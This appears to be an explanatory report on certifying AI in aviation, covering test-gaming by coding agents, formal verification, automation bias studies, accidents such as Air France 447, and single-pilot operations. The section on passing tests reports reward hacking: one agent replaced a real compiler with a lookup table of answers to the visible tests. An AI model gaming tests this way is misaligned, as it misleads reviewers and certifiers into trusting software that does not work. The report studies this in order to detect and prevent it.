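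The same project shows that a good score can be misleading. AI-written C code broke fewer of the checker's rules than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. Zinovyeva and colleagues concluded that the difference reflected certain habits of style rather than better code, because the checker searches for simple text patterns.

### Passing the tests without meeting the intent

An agent that keeps revising its work until the tests pass is optimising for the tests. Usually the easiest way to pass them is to write good software, but sometimes the agent finds an easier way, which researchers call reward hacking.

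Zhao and colleagues measured it by giving agents one set of tests and keeping another hidden. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden ones combine features as real users would, without adding requirements beyond the specification. If an agent passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap is 38 percentage points.

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, whatever its score on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation.

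In the most blatant case, an agent was building a C compiler and could see the programs used in the visible tests. It ran them through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program and returned the stored answer. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The automatic search discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

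Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. Far more often, agents wrote each feature separately, and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't handle columns from two joined tables. "Reward hacking" is a loose name for this, since a hurried programmer could make the same mistake without thinking about the tests. The cause makes little difference to a reviewer, because the code passes every visible test either way.

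Better models and better tests can narrow the gap, but they don't always close it. Stronger models in the study had smaller gaps, but still had them. The models tested included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones would probably do better. Sion and April's builder had no gap on its small, precisely specified services. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

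Constant human supervision didn't close the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a different C compiler, of 186,000 lines, with people guiding it throughout. It passed every test in a respected public suite, but that suite contains only valid programs. On Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests it scored 83%, against 98% on the visible ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. DO-178C would have helped, because it requires tests with abnormal as well as normal inputs.

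Tool qualification wasn't designed for the kind of errors AI agents make. A faulty conventional compiler mistranslates the same code in the same way every time, regardless of which tests an applicant plans to run. Tests can therefore find the fault, and engineers can then avoid the code that triggers it. An agent that has seen the tests tends to leave errors in cases they don't cover, and a second run may leave different errors. If a program passes 100 tests drawn at random from normal use, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 3% of such cases, but if the agent could see those tests while it worked, the engineer can conclude almost nothing about other cases.

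The natural remedy is to hide some tests from the agent. Sion and April's verifier returns only an example of what went wrong, not the test itself. Each example still reveals something about the test, so a team that sends the agent back to revise its work 50 times will eventually need new hidden tests.

The compiler example also gives a reason for people to keep reading some of the code. Under DO-178C, engineers trace code to the requirement it fulfils, and anyone doing that would have noticed within minutes that the "compiler" was a list of answers. The database fault would have been much harder to see. A quick look at how a program is organised may be worth an engineer's time even when a line-by-line review isn't.

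### Proofs that a small program can check

A machine-checked proof is the strongest available substitute for reading the code. It starts with a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what the program must do. For the fuel warning, with *L* and *R* as the kilograms of fuel in the left and right wings, the specification could be one line:

for all *L* and *R*: the warning is on if and only if |*L* − *R*| > 300

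The faulty draft checked only whether *L* − *R* > 300, so it disagrees with this specification when the right wing is too heavy. No valid proof could show that the draft meets the specification, because a proof has to hold for all values, including those that tests don't try.

An agent writes the proof in a program called a proof assistant. It proposes a step that splits the claim into simpler claims, then works on each until all are proved. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, checks that the finished proof follows the rules of logic. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an agent that completed one proof in under three minutes, making 59 attempts at steps. The proof assistant rejected the 48 attempts that failed, so they did no harm.

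Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing a proof, since the proof checker will reject an invalid one. This suits aviation's rules for tools unusually well, because nobody has to qualify the agent if a small, fixed program with one well-defined job checks everything the agent produces. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, also lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with proofs, though they still have to run tests on the actual hardware.

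Such proofs have been rare because they take so much labor. Tu and colleagues report that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 22 person-years, and verifying the CompCert compiler took six. Their own agent could prove only 31% of a set of claims taken from real programs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much larger result from October, produced with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, which would take a person 1.2 million hours at 150 lines an hour.

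The team took fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes, and automatically converted each one into a formal specification. Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used library that allowed data to overflow its assigned memory.

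These proofs establish less than the full correctness of the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specific ways into the libraries and show that, in each case, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) and of the Linux operating system.

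The faulty fuel warning would have met that standard, since it never crashes and just stays silent when the right wing is too heavy. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Proving that a program is correct requires someone to first write down what it should do. For zlib, the compression code in Linux, a published standard already specified this, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved the code conforms to it. For a new aircraft function, engineers have to write the standard themselves.

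### What the proof leaves to people

Sion and April use an older piece of logic, from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, to show where a proof stops. Let *R* be what people actually need, *S* the written specification, *W* the assumptions about the world in which the program runs, and *P* the program. The software is right if two things hold:

- *P* satisfies *S*
- *S* and *W* together guarantee *R*

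A proof checker can confirm that the program *P* satisfies the specification *S*. For the fuel warning, the requirement *R* might be that the crew always learns of an imbalance before the aircraft becomes hard to control. The assumptions about the world, *W*, include the accuracy of the fuel gauges, the units they report in and the behaviour of the processor. If a 300 kg imbalance is already too much for a light aircraft, or the gauges report pounds, the program can be provably correct and the crew can still be in trouble.

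Boeing's MCAS is a real example of this gap, because proving that the software met its requirements would not have tested the assumptions about pilots.

Reviewers of a formal specification have to look for several kinds of mistake. The specification can contain the same error as the code. If an engineer writes *L* − *R* > 300 in the specification, the faulty draft can be proved correct against it. A specification can also be empty. If it applies only when the imbalance is both above and below 300 kg, it never applies, so any program satisfies it. It can also leave out a case, such as a failed gauge.

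In its *Cryspen Series* (2026), part of a public dispute with the firm Cryspen, Symbolic Software alleged that a formal specification for a US encryption standard had computed a different function from the standard since the specification's first version in August 2024. It also alleged that the project had set its proof tool to accept without proof that the code matched this specification, while a status page listed that part as verified.

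Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes automatic checks for some of this. One rejects any proof that contains an unproved step. Another requires an example that meets the specification's conditions, which rules out contradictory specifications. A third plants bugs in the program and checks that the proof then fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is probably too weak. These checks can run without a person, but they can't establish whether 300 kg is the right number.

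The assumptions about the world need their own checks. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger at kirancodes.me fed random data to a compression program that had been proved correct and found a memory error in the supporting software it ran on, which the proof hadn't covered. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving properties of the compiled machine code, as Anthropic and Theorem did, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for the processors in most desktop computers. But a proof about one type of processor doesn't carry over to an avionics computer that uses another, and someone still has to show that the proof's model of the processor matches the real chip.

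Hickey proposes that engineers stop reading code and review only the specification, perhaps 25 lines instead of 5,000. In his tests on five small components, the extra cost of having an agent specify and prove its own code was modest, at less than three times the cost of unproved code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* goes further, arguing that human effort can stay constant however much code the agents produce. Its example was translating proofs from one formal language to another, where the single requirement that the translation mean the same as the original covers every item. But an aircraft's fuel, braking and pressurisation systems each need their own requirements, so the specification grows with the aircraft.

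Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that when proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing its assumptions. How well people review those is an open question. Hickey has designed an experiment on how easily people can read formal specifications, but he published the plan before testing any readers. Until there are results, an applicant who replaces code review with specification review will know that engineers have less to read, but not how many of the specification's errors they catch.

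## How reliably do people catch the errors of automated systems?

Psychologists have spent more than forty years studying how people monitor automated machinery. Their participants were often pilots, or students doing simplified versions of a pilot's tasks. In some experiments people caught almost every failure, and in others they missed most of them. The results depended largely on what else people had to do at the time and how steadily the machine had worked until then. Nobody has measured how many mistakes engineers catch in a formal specification.

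### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with whatever was too hard to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine for long periods and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both tasks.

Earlier studies had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

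Taking over from a machine is hard because control skills and knowledge of how a process behaves both fade without use. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over suddenly has had no such preparation, and the job needs more skill than normal because something has usually gone wrong by then.

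An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects. MITRE's list of automation-related accidents includes one from February 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into an unusual attitude.

Bainbridge argued that when a machine makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". This seems right for a controller who relies on AI to predict traffic 20 minutes ahead and no longer makes a separate prediction. It is too strong for a pilot using a landing aid in clear weather, who can see where the runway is.

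### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what they called automation-induced complacency. They asked 24 volunteers to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel, and supervise an automatic system that corrected engine faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for half of the volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

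The volunteers caught about 82% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, people detected these faults very efficiently in both conditions. They could evidently see the faults, but stopped looking for them when they had other work to do. That is a sensible way to treat a machine that behaves consistently, but it is a problem for certification because applicants try to make their systems behave consistently.

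In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid. She had 80 students do a tracking task, acknowledge waypoints on a map and watch a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

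Automation bias covers two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary information. The table shows the average number of correct responses, partly calculated from Skitka's totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
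|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Made no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives their accuracy with the aid as 65%, but her own average works out at 59%.) Students with the aid still did better overall, because they gained 11 correct responses on the events it handled well and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong.

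If a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88, the students would have been better off with no aid. In an aircraft the ratio could easily be higher, since a late radio call is usually harmless and an unnoticed instrument failure may not be.

To find out why people follow wrong instructions, Skitka also asked 70 other students to imagine that the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. She told them how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. People who make these errors may therefore be failing to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing what they see. Showing both readings side by side might help, though a real pilot rarely knows how reliable each source is in the current conditions.

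### Experienced pilots make the same errors

Professional experience doesn't stop people from missing many automation errors. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots missed roughly 55% of the failures that they could discover only by checking other displays, such as an altitude change that hadn't loaded correctly.

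The researchers also gave the pilots a false engine fire alert. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), they had reminded the pilots of five other indications of a fire, yet virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down on the false alert. Some pilots later remembered seeing signs of fire that hadn't been there, so pilots' own reports are a poor measure of whether they cross-check their instruments. The test was harsh, though, because airliners can fly safely on one engine, and ignoring a real fire could be much worse than shutting down a healthy engine.

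Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge had predicted. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full flight simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots, including those who rarely practised, still scanned their instruments and handled the aircraft fairly well.

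The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they had to break off the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have announced them.

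| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Pilots in the study detected 98% of the faults, but many went on following the faulty instrument, and half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the airspeed problem. An applicant who claims that pilots "catch" an AI system's errors therefore has to mean that the pilots correct those errors in time.

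Some of these results may be worse than they would be on a real flight, because the other pilot in the simulator was working for the researchers and offered no advice. A real colleague might have pointed out the working altimeter.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more trouble with the false airspeed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally control their attention, so some pilots may simply be better both at staying attentive and at these tasks.

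### When the machine chooses the action

All of these studies tested particular systems. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the broader claim that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They base this claim on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, and call the pattern the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has further to fall.

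The meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system from less to more automated and compared these ranks with how well people performed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. People's awareness of the situation also tended to be worse with more automation (−0.29). Six of the experiments compared automation that gathers or analyses information with automation that helps choose or carry out an action. In these, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

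The individual results show that only two of the six studies behind the −0.90 measured performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 is also a rank correlation, so it measures how consistently performance got worse, not by how much.

EASA's AI levels are based on the same four functions as the meta-analysis. People's ability to recover from errors may start to fall within Level 1, while the pilot still has full authority and before the machine starts making decisions at Level 2. Some of the experiments tested systems that only recommended an action, which EASA puts at Level 1B. One of them compared a display that showed pilots where ice had formed with one that showed them what to do about it.

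A direct test would compare the same pilots' performance with information alone (Level 1A) and with recommendations (Level 1B). *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a suitable design from emergency medicine. Participants judged 12 short cases, some without AI support, some with information from a simulated AI system, and some with both information and recommendations from it. The researchers deliberately made some of the recommendations wrong.

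Researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect applies to skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators in a full nuclear control room simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study didn't properly test the effect. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether anyone can predict performance in a complex system from experiments of this kind, since the system's behaviour emerges from the interaction of many parts.

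This objection has some force for aviation. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts in a realistic simulation, and an airliner's cockpit is more like a nuclear control room than a student's computer task. The meta-analysis gives regulators a good reason to scrutinize systems that recommend or choose actions, but it doesn't establish how often people miss errors at any given AI level.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

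Showing people the reasons for AI advice may not stop them from following it too readily. Recent experiments that count responses to right and wrong advice separately have had discouraging results, though most were done outside aviation.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw a single merged piece of advice, while others saw the advice broken down by type of input, with explanations.

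| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Merged advice, no explanation | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Separate advice with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The fuller display made people more willing to accept advice of either kind. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong, which it measures as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

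where *H* is the share of wrong advice that people override, *F* is the share of correct advice that they override, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who can't tell good advice from bad scores zero. The figures in the table give about 0.31 without explanations and 0.38 with them, so people were only slightly better than guessing in both cases.

Across all conditions, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. Participants responded appropriately about 64% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who accepted everything, so their oversight made the results worse. The fuller display raised the share of appropriate responses from about 62% to 67%, because correct advice was more common than wrong advice. A manufacturer could truthfully report this as an improvement, even though people caught fewer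 errors.

In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation made them more confident without further improving their accuracy. People recovered from wrong predictions least often when they saw explanations written by a language model, and most often when they saw the system's probabilities. These differences weren't statistically significant, so there is no firm case yet for displaying probabilities.

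In these two experiments, explanations had a much clearer effect on trust or confidence than on error detection. Pilots might do better because they know their subject and can sometimes check an explanation for themselves. For example, if a landing aid highlights the painted markings it used to find the runway, a pilot can look for them through the window. The pilot couldn't do this if the aid only reported that it was confident because the image matched its training data.

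Another option is to help pilots earlier in the decision. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) draws on several studies of pilots and decision aids by Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang's group asked 32 professional pilots to choose diversion airports. Continuous support during the flight, rather than a recommendation at the end, helped the pilots think beyond the system's limits. This fits Bainbridge's point that people need time to build an understanding of what is going on.

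### Air France 447 and Überlingen

Air France flight 447 shows how a sudden handover can go wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two pilots to fly by hand while the captain was on a rest break. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

The pilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and the wrong speed readings lasted less than a minute. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

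The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped because the measured speed had become so low that the system treated the reading as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot trying to work out what was happening could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The crew in this accident had the authority to act and a clear signal that the automation had stopped, but they did not understand the aircraft's state and had very little time to work it out. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study coped better with false airspeed, and 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. However, they were in a simulator and expected to have their flying tested.

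On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after approaching each other at the same altitude. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him, but couldn't get through.

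The controller noticed the conflict about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. A few seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

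The Tupolev crew followed the controller over a collision-avoidance system that was right, so automation bias played no part in their choice. They needed a rule, set in advance, about which instruction to follow, and training pilots to be more sceptical of automation wouldn't have helped. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller and the system. After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow the system even when a controller contradicts it.

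An AI system that advises controllers could bring this problem back. If it suggests a descent and the controller relays the instruction, the pilot hears a human voice and cannot tell that the instruction came from a machine.

### What accident counts leave out

Counts of fatal crashes leave out the flights on which pilots recover from an automated system's error. On 7 October 2008, faulty data from one sensor unit led the flight-control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down sharply, twice. The manoeuvres injured more than 100 people, but the pilots regained control each time and landed safely. The Lion Air crew who flew the faulty 737 MAX the day before its fatal flight also landed safely.

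PARC/CAST, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, also tried to look at normal flights. Its 2013 report on flight deck automation drew partly on observations made in the cockpit. The group found that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

In 2019, NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook made a rough calculation from the estimate that crews manage malfunctions on 20% of flights. Airlines made about 244 million jet flights in ten years, so crews would have managed malfunctions on about 49 million of them. There were 388 accidents over the same period, and if human error contributed to 80% of those, it was a factor in about 310. Pilots would then have handled a malfunction successfully about 157,000 times for every accident involving human error.

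This helps correct the idea that people are the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the same case from theory, arguing that specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability even though their own remedies, such as procedures and automation, work only because people adapt them to circumstances.

The ratio of 157,000 to one still isn't a success rate for catching dangerous errors. Many of the malfunctions were presumably minor and would have harmed nobody if the crew had done nothing. In most cases the aircraft probably announced the fault and the crew had a checklist for it. The ratio is therefore little guide to how reliably crews catch errors when the machine gives no sign of them, which is the case that matters most for a trained model.

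To measure how reliably pilots catch a landing aid's errors, an airline could search its flight recorder data and software logs for every approach on which the aid misplaced the runway, including those that ended without incident, and count how often the pilots responded.

### Which remedies work?

Telling people to be careful hasn't worked well. Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Instructing them to verify all of the aid's messages made no significant difference to their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Working in pairs didn't reduce errors either, though the pairs were students who met in a laboratory, not trained crews.

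Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to an average of 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after the usual training. It didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. For Skitka's result, "can't eliminate" might be fairer than "can't prevent".

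Experiencing failures seems to help more than being told about them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who had experienced an automated aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The kind of practice also matters. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airlines did no better than other pilots. They suspect this is because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

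Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift. Parasuraman and colleagues tried something similar in 1996 by briefly handing the engine-monitoring task back to their participants, who caught more failures after the automation resumed. This is some of the better evidence for any remedy, but it comes from a simple task. An airline would also have to choose moments when flying by hand adds little risk.

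Extra activity isn't enough to help people catch errors if it has nothing to do with finding them. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

Planting errors can keep people alert and measure how well they catch them. Airport security already does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Nobody should plant a dangerous error in a real flight, but planting one is safe in a simulator, or in an engineering review if someone removes it afterwards.

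Engineers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. Suppose a manager hides 20 errors in a long report, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewer has found about 75% of the real errors too, so the report contained about 40 and about ten remain. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot, which is likely when they are mistakes such as wrong units and the real errors are missing hazards.

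The evidence most strongly supports better alerts, at least for faults that a designer can foresee. In Skitka's first experiment, students with an aid responded correctly to 94% of the events that it announced properly, compared with 82% for students without one. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" fits these results.

Alerts can also be too frequent. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and its alert goes off falsely once in 1,000 hours, pilots will get about 100 false alerts for each real one and will have good reason to doubt the alert.

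### From the laboratory to an airline crew

An applicant can't use a miss rate from one of these experiments in a safety argument. Most participants were students with little training and nothing at stake. They often worked alone, on tasks much simpler than flying. A professional crew with a good display might miss far fewer errors than the 41% missed in Skitka's experiment.

There are also reasons to expect a crew to do worse than participants in an experiment, who know that someone is watching them and meet failures often. The aid in Skitka's experiment was wrong on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour. If a landing aid makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would encounter one about every 125 years. People miss far more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking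 for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The laboratory results are more useful for casting doubt on claims about how reliably pilots catch errors than for supporting them. In one experiment, 12 of 16 experienced pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, so it would be unreasonable to assume without further evidence that pilots will correct 99% of similar errors. But that result doesn't establish how often pilots would correct them in another aircraft with a different display and a working alert.

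A convincing trial would use ordinary airline crews with the actual interface and introduce a single unexpected error late in a long, uneventful simulator session. Each crew could take part only once. If 30 crews all corrected the error in time, the applicant could claim with 95% confidence only that crews miss fewer than about one in ten such errors.

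## Can an AI system replace the second pilot?

On an airliner, each pilot checks the other as well as the automation. According to EASA, European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft makers want EASA to relax this rule for part of long flights. The remaining pilot would share work with the aircraft's systems instead of with a colleague. This makes reduced crews the most practical test so far of the step from cooperation (Level 2A) to collaboration (Level 2B). Much of what the makers propose is conventional automation with no AI level, but some of the second pilot's work is hard to automate without AI.

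### One pilot in cruise, or one pilot throughout

In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, and both are at the controls at all other times. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), which EASA treats as a possible later stage, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight. Both would have to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot operations.

Airlines already let one pilot nap during a flight. Under EASA's guidance on "controlled rest", the nap can last up to 45 minutes, and the pilot then has to wait another 20 before taking control. An eMCO rest period would last two to two and a half hours, and the resting pilot would leave the flight deck. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting, and eMCO is meant to reduce the number airlines need.

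### What the second pilot contributes

Jason Ambrosi is president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 press release from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), he says two pilots look for each other's mistakes, split the work in an emergency, and cover for each other if one becomes incapacitated. A second pilot can also challenge a bad decision. This differs from catching slips, because a pilot who has set the wrong altitude will usually accept the correction, but one who has decided to continue into bad weather may argue.

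| Contribution of the second pilot | What an AI assistant can offer now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | Checks on predictable tasks | Checks on unexpected tasks and on judgement |
| Shared workload | Prototypes that handle radio clearances or compare options | Evidence that the help holds up in a complex failure |
| Cover for incapacitation | Some warning of drowsiness from eye tracking, and steady cruise on autopilot | Detection of confusion or partial incapacitation as quickly as a colleague would notice it |
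| Challenge to a bad decision | A list of options and uncertainties | A way to object unprompted, and a rule for what happens if the pilot persists |

A simulator experiment shows how a second pilot can help catch an error by challenging a decision. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a pilot who was alone in the cockpit during a medical emergency in the cabin and made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the choice using FORDEC, a method that takes a crew through facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check.

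FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in EASA's September 2026 AI competition, seems to take its name from this method. Ryan reports that the tool, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and that Kairós says the pilot "remains the decision-maker". It might have helped the pilot in the simulator if the pilot had consulted it and its data had included whatever made the airport a poor choice. A colleague who walks into the cockpit can ask "why there?" without being consulted.

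Other prototypes deal with workload. Boeing is researching an automatic taxi system that listens to the ground controller's clearance, reads it back, plans a route and, once the crew has confirmed it, steers the aircraft along it. EASA describes it as designed for a normal two-pilot crew, with one pilot monitoring it. An EASA event featured two digital assistants, JARVIS from Collins and DARWIN from Honeywell. Going by its full name, DARWIN is meant to reduce workload and support collaboration, which is much less than replacing a pilot.

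The most complete virtual co-pilot is Proxima, a fictional system that EASA invented for its 2024 concept paper because it knew of no compelling real example of Level 2 beyond research. Proxima would support a single pilot in a large airliner. It would track what the pilot is doing, detect when the pilot lacks information relevant to a decision, and use sensors and cameras to monitor for overload or incapacitation. In EASA's example, the autopilot fails during the descent to Frankfurt, and the pilot flies the approach by hand while Proxima can handle navigation, the radio and the autopilot failure.

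Language models have improved enormously since then, and a current one could probably hold a sensible conversation about a diversion. There is little evidence on whether it would do so reliably with a failed sensor and a pilot who is half asleep.

### What EASA's study tested

EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and partners to find out whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) could be as safe as flying with two pilots. They started from a description of how two-pilot crews handle some two dozen situations, from routine radio calls to fires, and worked through each one with a single pilot at the controls. They also reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two experiments. One used an A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures.

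Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO, which is a weaker claim than that eMCO is dangerous. The researchers couldn't estimate how well several planned systems would work because the manufacturers hadn't given them details. EASA also points out that the study used current cockpits as its reference. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), covers flying with one pilot throughout the flight.

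An incapacitated pilot can collapse, but can also become confused or drowsy without any obvious sign. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, crewmates took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues want a monitoring system to match that speed, but found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Eye tracking may struggle with sunglasses and changing light. Software that checks for illogical inputs can't help during long stretches of cruise when the pilot makes no inputs.

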